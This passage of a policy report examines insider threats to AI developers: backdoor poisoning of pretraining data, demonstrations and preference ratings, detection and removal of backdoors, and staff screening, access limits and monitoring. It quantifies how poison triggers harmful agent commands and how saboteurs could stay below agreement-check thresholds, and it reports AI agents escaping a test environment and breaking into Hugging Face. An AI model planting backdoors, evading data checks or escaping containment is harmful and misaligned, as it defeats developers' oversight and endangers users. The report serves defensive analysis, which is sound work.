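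Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, made 32 attempts at each test request. It ran the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, but a working agent may well meet the same trigger many times. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have alerted the developer.

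Larger models were more vulnerable. The folder-name trigger worked on 13.1% of requests to the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% of requests to the one with 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents can install a behaviour this harmful. No annotator could write half a million documents by hand, but a data manager could add a file containing that many to the pretraining collection.

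### Poisoned demonstrations

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage, in which a model learns from demonstrations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger phrase. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also installed a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

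An annotator who writes ten demonstrations a day would produce 90 in nine working days. This is therefore the stage at which one dishonest annotator comes closest to planting a backdoor alone. However, the company's reviewers would have to miss all or most of the 90 examples, and later training could weaken the backdoor.

In other experiments, the poisoned share of the training data was also small. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites one in which poisoning 0.1% of the training examples raised the rate of negative responses from zero to 40%.

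### Poisoned ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early study of poisoned human ratings, simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then picks the more harmful answer, so that the finished model would obey any harmful request containing that word. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer of two answers higher, and what happened to the main model.

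| Share of ratings poisoned | Reward model correct, without the word | Reward model correct, with the word | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | Safe |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% | No general backdoor |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | Backdoor only with longer training, or on one narrow topic |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Backdoor works on many topics |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Stronger backdoor |

With 0.5% of the ratings poisoned (212 ratings), the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger word was present. Corrupting the main model took about ten times as many poisoned ratings, roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the training method resists poisoning because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

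The figures assume that the person who wrote each request also rated the answers, that nobody checked the ratings, and that the developer reused the same requests in the final round of training. These assumptions favour the attacker, so the thresholds are best treated as estimates for a company with weak controls.

Later tests show that a 5% threshold would not hold for every model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset for 22 models, trying to make each one mention a chosen brand or political subject after a trigger. On average, the poisoning raised the frequency of these mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. Llama 2 was less vulnerable with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but Qwen 2.5 was far more vulnerable with 14 billion than with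 7 billion.

Fu and colleagues trained the models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and rewrote the preferred answers to include the brand or subject. An annotator who edits answers could do this, as could anyone with access to the stored data, but an annotator who can only choose between two answers could not.

Other researchers have reported lower thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to create a backdoor under direct training, and others in which reversing only 0.3% of ratings manipulated a model. But in the 0.3% attacks, the attackers analysed the data to choose which ratings to reverse. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise studies an attacker who alters selected ratings in a finished dataset, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025)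 analyses the smallest number of reversals needed to reach a given result. An annotator who sees only their own work cannot make that selection, so these lower figures apply better to a data manager who can open the whole file.

Theory also suggests that adding new ratings is less efficient than altering existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites an analysis showing that an attacker who can only add ratings may need many of them.

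### How many annotators it would take

Suppose 200 annotators each supply 500 of 100,000 ratings, or 0.5%. If Rando and Tramèr's thresholds apply, one annotator who corrupts all their own ratings could plant the backdoor in the reward model. Getting the backdoor into the main model would take 5,000 corrupt ratings, or ten annotators acting together.

A company can make this much harder by sending each request to a randomly chosen second annotator, so that the person who wrote the trigger no longer picks the answer. Ten accomplices could still write 5,000 requests containing the trigger, but another accomplice would rate only about 226 of them (5,000 × 9/199). Honest annotators would rate the rest, and their ratings would train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

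The company can also have three randomly chosen annotators rate each pair of answers and accept the majority's choice. Two accomplices would then have to rate the same pair to control the result.

| How the company collects ratings | Share that ten accomplices control | Accomplices needed to control 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators write requests and rate the answers themselves | 5% | 10 |
| A random second annotator rates the answers | 0.23% | About 45 |
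| Three random annotators rate each pair, and the majority decides | 0.66% | 28 |
| Any of these, but a dishonest data manager edits the merged file | As much as the manager changes | None besides the manager |

The figures for three annotators assume that the trigger is already in the requests and that honest annotators always pick the safer answer. In practice, honest annotators often disagree, which gives a single accomplice the deciding vote. Corrupted ratings also do the most damage in these close calls. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed 30% of the ratings in a dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing the pairs with the smallest difference in quality nearly destroyed the reward models' ability to tell good answers from bad, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

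Random assignment works only if accomplices cannot arrange to receive the same items. One person who controls several traded accounts can act as several accomplices. A labelling firm that passes a whole batch to one subcontractor may also undo the randomness without telling the developer.

Extra annotators and agreement checks do not stop a data manager who edits the file after the company has merged the ratings, because both come before the edit. The manager can reverse 5,000 choices in one operation.

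Such an edit could go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recounts that a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found the error by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. That error was an accident, but a deliberate change to 5% of the ratings would be much less obvious.

### Checks on the data

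Most companies that check ratings start by measuring how often annotators agree. Wu cites a 63% agreement rate between researchers and annotators for the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. With agreement that low, a saboteur could pass off some deliberately wrong ratings as ordinary disagreement.

Suppose the company compares each of an annotator's 500 ratings with an honest colleague's, and honest people agree 63% of the time. Someone who reversed every rating would agree only 37% of the time and would be easy to spot. Someone who reversed a quarter of them would agree 56.5% of the time, about three standard errors below normal, which is a reasonable threshold for investigation. To avoid investigation, each saboteur could reverse no more than about 125 ratings, so corrupting 5,000 would take 40 saboteurs instead of ten.

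Real annotators vary more than this calculation allows. Wu's 50 participants, who had no apparent reason to cheat, agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A company that used the rule above might accuse many honest people. It can reduce this risk by comparing annotators on clear cases, where honest people should agree, and by having someone read a sample of the disagreements.

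Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning. When Wu reversed a random 10% of ratings, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the damage, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. They also measured general damage, so they might miss a backdoor, which leaves most behaviour unchanged.

Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices would not help much either, because they may sincerely vouch for a record that has been altered. Wu had participants choose between two AI answers and then, on some trials, showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many explained why the answer they had rejected was better.

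A provenance record does not rely on memory. The company fingerprints each rating when the annotator submits it, then checks the merged file against the fingerprints before training. A labelling firm could do the same for its deliveries. This check would reveal all 5,000 ratings that the data manager reversed, as long as the manager cannot also rewrite the fingerprints. It would not reveal a rating that was already false when the annotator submitted it, so it complements agreement checks.

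The case for provenance records rests on reasoning about how they work, without support from a trial. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recommends careful checks on the sources of data and models. However, the US government research programme it describes tested defences on finished models and did not cover the search for poisoned data.

Researchers are also working on training methods that tolerate bad data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods designed to withstand a limited number of reversed ratings, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* suggests rewriting training text to remove poison. Rewriting could disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it may help less against the poison that Hu and colleagues found most effective, a false rule stated in ordinary prose, because a faithful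 rewrite might keep the rule.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

If poisoned data reaches training, the company can still check the finished model for backdoors. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, had research teams build detectors and test them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The two main approaches were looking for statistical oddities in the weights and working backwards to an input or output that reveals the backdoor. The usual measure was the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5.

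In a 2024 round with language models, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0, but the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly the level of guessing. Less reliable backdoors matter because an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with one that works occasionally. The test was small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05 points.

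Detectors also raised false alarms, because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors. The programme did not cover language models with more than 7 billion parameters, or agents of the kind that Hu and colleagues poisoned. A clean result from a detector is therefore useful evidence about a small model but much weaker evidence about a leading one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a known backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repair can leave some of it behind.

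More training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor even if nobody has found it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor. When they poisoned the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, but these showed the model answering German questions in English, which directly contradicted the poisoned examples. A company that does not know what the backdoor does cannot write such precise corrections.

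Hu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their agents went through three stages of clean post-training, including safety examples and practice at typing commands. The folder-name backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The training taught the agents to use a computer but did not contradict the false rule they had learned earlier. Souly and colleagues used far less poison, which may also explain part of the difference.

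Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, so they recommend limiting what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These limits could stop the harmful download whatever the trigger was, but the researchers did not test them.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In most of these experiments, the researchers placed the poison directly into the training data. An outsider who posts text on the web depends on the developer's software collecting it and the filters keeping it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) built a method to estimate whether planted text survives these steps. They concluded that public discussion pages are a feasible route into pretraining data, but that researchers need to measure whether the text survives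 rather than assume it does. Some planted text does get through, as the lone researcher who got a backdoor into DeepSeek R1 showed.

A data manager has a clear advantage because they may know the filters and can add a file after filtering is finished. The manager also knows the mix of data, which outsiders have to guess. An annotator is unlikely to know the filters or the mix. Many developers now train the model on more high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether poison survives this stage.

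The experiments also leave out colleagues who might notice the poisoning. A reviewer would probably question 250 documents that end in gibberish, or a strange word that keeps appearing in one annotator's requests. Poison that reads like routine technical writing would attract less attention. Staff tend to investigate when something breaks, as ByteDance's training runs reportedly did, but a model with a well-made backdoor passes its usual tests. A company that wants its staff to catch a backdoor needs them to check before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring a second person to compare every change to the merged data with the original records.

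## Evidence on screening, access limits and monitoring

A second person who compares every data change with the original records can catch a dishonest manager without first suspecting anyone. Screening requires the company to judge who is untrustworthy and keep them away from anything valuable, which is much harder when almost everyone it examines is loyal.

### Identity and background checks

Employers check identities to stop people who apply under false names, but the check fails if the stolen identity is convincing. KnowBe4's background check on its false applicant found nothing wrong because it covered the real American whose name he was using. An employer can make this deception much harder by having new staff show original documents in person and collect their laptops at an office. This takes an engineer a day's travel, but a labelling firm could hardly do it for thousands of freelancers.

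Commercial background checks cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The investigation for a US government security clearance also covers the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and lying to the investigators can have legal consequences. The paper suggests extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or running selected parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Its experts ranked such vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness.

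The argument for deeper checks is that they can reveal debts or foreign ties that a recruiter could exploit. It is not based on comparing how often vetted and unvetted staff betray their employers. Two-thirds of the spies in Herbig's study held a clearance, but this doesn't show that clearances are useless, because people without one rarely have secrets to sell.

A bigger weakness of screening applicants is that most insiders in the British study of about 120 decided to act after they had joined. Only 6% had taken the job in order to do harm. If the same were true of AI companies, a perfect test of applicants' intentions would prevent about one case in 17, though checks might prevent a few more by turning away people with serious money problems. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends repeating the checks periodically, and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

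### Polygraphs

A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. Some US agencies use it to screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this use and used an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to illustrate the problem.

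The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a random liar would score as more deceptive than a random truthful person 90% of the time. The panel thought real screening would be less accurate. An agency can set a low threshold for failing the test, which catches more spies, or a high one, which wrongly fails fewer loyal staff.

| How readily the test fails people | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
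|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Reluctantly | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the first setting, about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the second, the agency has few innocent people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and may attract less suspicion than before.

The panel based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer than a question about a specific incident, such as whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. An AI researcher who is asked whether they have ever revealed confidential information may think of a dozen conference conversations and not know the answer. The National Research Council called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak".

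Spies can also prepare for the test. For example, silently counting backwards may change a person's physical reactions, according to IT World Canada. Truthful people can fail because they are anxious. The review cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that examiners expect from liars.

Polygraphs may deter some spies and prompt some confessions even if the test is inaccurate, as long as people believe in it. But managers who believe in it may relax other precautions. The panel concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraph screening, and that a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Congress told the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to consider the review when revising its polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed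 expanding the screening and abolishing it among the options.

Since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, so an AI company's employees would probably take one only as part of a government security clearance.

### Five hostile insiders among 5,000 staff

The same problem affects any method of picking out disloyal people, including questionnaires and software that scores behaviour. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are hostile, and uses a test that catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test finds four of the five hostile staff, but it also flags about 250 of the 4,995 loyal ones.

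The chance that a flagged person is hostile is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *s* is the share of hostile people the test catches, *f* is the share of loyal people it wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all staff who are hostile. Here *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.001, which gives 1.6%, or about one in 63. A company that dismissed everyone the test flagged would lose about 5% of its workforce and still employ one of the hostile insiders.

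A second, equally accurate test would narrow the list to about three hostile people and 12 or 13 innocent ones if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But the errors may well be related, since somebody who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

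Nobody knows how many hostile insiders an AI company has. If 50 of the 5,000 were hostile, about one in seven of the people flagged would be hostile. If none were, the test would still flag 250 people.

### Limits on access

A company can avoid much of this problem by reducing the number of people who can do serious harm. Suppose each of the 5,000 employees is equally likely to be one of the five hostile ones. If 1,000 people can copy the model weights, the chance that at least one of them is hostile is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If only 50 people can, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%. The table compares reducing access in this way with giving the earlier test to everyone who has access and removing access from anyone it flags.

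| People who can copy the weights | Screening | Chance that at least one is hostile | Loyal people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 67% | None |
| 1,000 | Yes | 18% | About 50 |
| 50 | No | 5% | None |
| 50 | Yes | 1% | 2 or 3 |

Cutting the group with access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk more than screening all 1,000 does, and it puts nobody under suspicion. It also makes screening more practical, because a company can carefully investigate two or three doubtful results.

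The calculation is too optimistic if an outsider picks the target, because a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will look only among those 50 engineers. Two-person authorisation helps. If one engineer has taken a bribe and the system picks the approver at random from the other 49, the briber would need about 24 more accomplices for an even chance that the approver is one of them. This holds only if a refused request triggers an investigation, since otherwise the engineer could keep asking until the system picked an accomplice.

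The approver may not look closely. A colleague scanned Ding's badge as a favour, and a busy engineer might approve a friend's request for the same reason. The storage system also has to enforce the rule, or someone can bypass it, as happened with Grok's instructions at xAI. An administrator should need another person's approval to switch off the rule.

Limits on outgoing data work against anyone who starts a transfer, including a hacker with a stolen login. Algorithmic insights can leave in a short message, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add controls on copying text and capturing screens, and ban personal devices and removable drives from AI research. The device ban is important because a phone camera can defeat the screen controls, as the Coinbase case showed.

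They rely most on compartmentalisation, and make it stricter at each security level. The table lists some of the measures they add at each level to protect insights.

| Security level | Measures for staff | Limits on access | Expected effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Small |
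| 3 | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Formal compartments, with special privileges granted only when needed | Noticeable |
| 4 | Reporting of relationships, travel rules, compulsory holidays, review of publications | Encryption between compartments, and two people for the most sensitive insights | Severe |
| 5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, possibly living on site | Nobody belongs to two of the top compartments, and nobody works on insights remotely | Severe |

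Screening appears one level later than basic need-to-know rules and protection for whistleblowers, which cost less.

Strict compartments particularly hinder AI research because a new method often combines ideas from several teams. A researcher who cannot see how a colleague prepared the data may repeat an experiment or miss the reason it failed. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether protecting a particular insight was worth the disruption, though they did not dispute that the strictest measures would be expensive or that states were a serious threat. Their views are the main evidence on how much compartments disrupt research, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe the discoveries a team would have made with more freedom.

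Limits on access to the weights slow work much less, because few people need to export the file and a second approval adds only minutes to a rare task. Requiring a second approval for every experiment would be a serious burden.

### How investigators caught insiders

Monitoring covers people who passed the hiring checks and need their access. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (2004), a study by Carnegie Mellon's CERT computer security team and the US Secret Service, examined 23 insider incidents. In 61% of them, people who were not responsible for security, many of them customers, noticed the problem. Computer logs then helped identify the culprit in about three-quarters of the cases.

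Most of these insiders were after money, and a customer may notice when it disappears. A company that loses a copy of a file still has the original, so there may be nothing to notice. Monitoring software has also improved since 2004. Still, some of the AI cases followed a similar pattern to the one in that study, in which a person raises the alarm and the logs then show who was responsible. Google searched its older logs after learning that Ding had presented his company in Beijing, and OpenAI used camera footage to identify a suspect after a sweep found the recorder. By xAI's account, Li is an exception, because a log review raised the alarm.

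Logs are more useful for finding a specific fact, such as who opened a certain file last Tuesday, than for picking out a disloyal person from ordinary activity. Suppose monitoring software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 loyal employees each working day. In a company of 5,000, that produces about five false alarms a day, or 1,250 a year. If the company also had five hostile insiders and each set off one alarm, investigators would have to find five real cases among 1,255 alarms, and they would soon get used to closing alerts quickly.

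Investigators will get fewer false alarms if they monitor access to the most valuable files instead of scoring everyone's behaviour. An engineer may have many innocent reasons to work at three in the morning, but very few to copy a model's complete weights to an unfamiliar machine.

Employers also commonly fail to connect the warning signs, as happened at Coinbase. The British study found that employers had often made poor use of their audit records, and that departments had not shared what they knew. A single team that receives reports from managers, IT staff and suppliers is more likely to see the pattern, though it will also hold a lot of private information about staff.

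A company can sweep for hidden devices without suspecting anybody, and one such sweep found the recorder at OpenAI. But prosecutors say Alfozan had recordings from throughout September, so earlier sweeps may have missed something or been too infrequent. A sweep of an empty room also cannot find a phone that someone carries in and out.

At the fourth security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" and compulsory holidays. In a canary trap, a company gives people slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy points to its source. This can identify a leaker only after the information is out, and researchers may waste time on false technical details. Compulsory holidays can expose a scheme that needs daily attention, but do little against somebody who copies a file once.

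### Foreign contacts, personal problems and departures

Requiring staff to report foreign contacts gives the company a chance to step in before a contact who has offered a free trip asks for documents. This depends on staff complying, and in MITRE's test no more than 39% reported even the most obvious approach. A broad rule also produces many useless reports when staff have relatives and colleagues all over the world. Asking staff to report unusual requests, gifts and offers of paid work would give the security team fewer but more useful reports.

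Confidential help is meant to reach people before they become insider threats. *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), the CERT team's second study with the Secret Service, examined 49 cases and found that a negative event at work had triggered most of the attacks. Most of the attackers had already behaved in ways that worried colleagues.

Many people are passed over for promotion or quarrel with a manager, and almost none of them sabotage anything, so these signs are a better reason to offer help than to make an accusation. Offering counselling, a loan or a new manager to 100 unhappy employees does no harm to the 99 or more who were never a threat. The evidence that this prevents attacks comes from case histories rather than trials, but the other benefits may justify the cost.

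Staff will use such a service only if they trust it. They will tell a counsellor very little if the counsellor passes everything to the security team, and vetting that asks about mental health treatment may discourage them from seeking it. A company could let an outside provider keep these conversations private unless there is a threat of serious harm, and offer a separate security contact for people facing blackmail.

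The evidence for careful exit procedures is better. In the 2005 study, fewer than half of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Closing accounts and changing shared passwords on the day someone leaves would have stopped some of them at almost no cost. CERT later found that many employees who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving, so it recommended reviewing logs from that period.

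Focusing on leavers also raises the base rate. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 employees leave each year and ten of them take confidential files. A log review as accurate as the earlier test would find eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 25 others, so roughly one flagged person in four would have taken something. The company would need to review only two leavers per working day. The review cannot detect what people remember, and someone who plans far ahead can copy files months before resigning, as Ding did.

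### Nationality and lost recruits

US law generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin. Excluding people from certain countries is the easiest way to make a screening programme look strict, but it screens poorly. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including five hostile insiders, and 500 of the employees, including two of the insiders, come from one country. Employees from that country would be six times as likely to be hostile insiders as the rest of the staff, but excluding them would turn away 498 loyal people and leave three hostile insiders in the company.

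Suspicion also does harm when nobody is dismissed. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a series of federal investigations into links with China. Fear was widespread, and it led some scientists to consider leaving the country or to avoid applying for federal grants. These scientists work at universities rather than AI companies, but the two compete for many of the same people.

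Defenders of closer vetting reply that a company leaves its staff unprotected if it ignores the pressure foreign governments put on employees and their relatives. A company can act on this concern without singling out a nationality by requiring everyone in a sensitive job to report approaches and by basing access on what each job requires.

*AI Security Priorities* supports deeper vetting but concedes that overly strict rules can slow research and drive away talented people. Such rules can also leave only one person able to do an essential task. That person becomes an obvious target for recruiters, and the company may hesitate to suspend them when something looks wrong. These problems are much smaller if a company reserves the most intrusive checks for the few people who can copy weights or change training data in bulk.

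### The dismissals at OpenAI

Measures against leaks can also discourage employees from reporting dangers. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the news became public on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

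OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers because an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations but did not disclose the details.

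The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
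- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter states that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, which IT failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

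OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company or being the source of a September news article about one of its models.

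Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, because someone leaking secrets would want to use them, but so would many people who value privacy. The messages also delete a record that could have cleared an innocent person, so a company has good reason to require staff to use a channel that keeps messages when they discuss its work with outsiders.

The accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be partly right if a general ban on sharing sensitive information was clear but nobody had spelled out how it applied to an evaluator OpenAI had invited in. Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious leak, an honest misunderstanding or unwelcome safety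 work.

The dismissals may also affect uninvolved colleagues. The letter warns that staff who cannot tell where the limits are will become afraid to speak. That would weaken security, because staff often see a problem first. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking what the three had shared and why they were fired for it. Their letter, which Constantin describes, also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face break-in.

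OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had written a memo to the board arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign theft, and he says OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #8* that this, if true, sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

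Monitoring can't easily separate a whistleblower from a thief, since both may open documents outside their usual work and contact outsiders privately. A company can reduce the confusion by writing down which evaluators staff may talk to, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for rules of this kind. If staff use a channel that records these conversations, an honest employee can later prove what they said. Staff also need a way to take complaints about management to the board or a regulator without their managers reading them. Somebody outside the management chain should review any dismissal that follows such a complaint.

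## What AI companies have in place: disclosures, outside reviews and legal duties

Companies seldom publish details of how they vet and monitor staff, partly because those details would help an attacker. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own safety documents and from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources. Regulators and investors can hold a company to a published commitment. An anonymous source may describe daily practice more frankly, but outsiders usually cannot check the account.

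### Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed descriptions of its defences. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026. The company also publishes a policy on reporting breaches of the framework and protecting staff from retaliation when they report them.

Anthropic describes its security in separate risk reports. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 protections, which cover its more capable models, were meant to stop attackers who do not work for a state, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". It put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, along with state hackers who use previously unknown methods.

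Anthropic calls any insider "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The word is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. It would cover an ordinary cluster engineer who takes a bribe and has no ties to an intelligence service. These are the employees who could most easily copy the weights. Anthropic has some defences against them but does not claim that those defences are good enough.

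The table lists the ten controls on access to weights that Anthropic described in February. The second column is an inference about an engineer who already has permission to work with the weights.

| Control | Would it hinder an engineer with access? |
|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Yes |
| Approval by a second employee for access to weights | Yes, if the approver checks properly |
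| A block on saving weights to outside cloud storage | Yes |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Yes, by revealing a copy more than by preventing it |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Partly |
| Only approved company devices can sign in | Little, because the engineer has one |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Little |
| Refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved locations | Little, if the engineer is in the office |
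| Hardware security keys | No |
| A new sign-in every hour for privileged users | No |

All ten can help against an outsider who has tricked an employee, but only the first four clearly restrain a willing engineer. Vetting and staff training are not on the list. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, but it did not say whom it vets or how.

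In August Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and said no leading developer could yet defend against them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because each new data centre or cloud provider gives attackers another way in, and because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities.

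The August document also describes how Anthropic's annotators were screened, which developers rarely make public. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, not by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even a person trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

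The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so Anthropic had to search old transcripts for misuse. An AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about weapons, but Anthropic searched for harmful biological content, so it would not have found an annotator leaking instructions or giving false ratings.

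Anthropic also learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors at labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut this off within 90 minutes of finding out, and said nobody took model weights or customer data. This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported that month, although the two accounts describe different methods.

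The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a risk, so Anthropic had ten controls around its weights but knew little about tens of thousands of people who helped to train its models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic nevertheless argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That phrase would presumably cover an insider who secretly trained a model to serve somebody else. Weak screening at the vendors makes this conclusion less reassuring, though an annotator would still have to get poisoned examples past any checks on the data.

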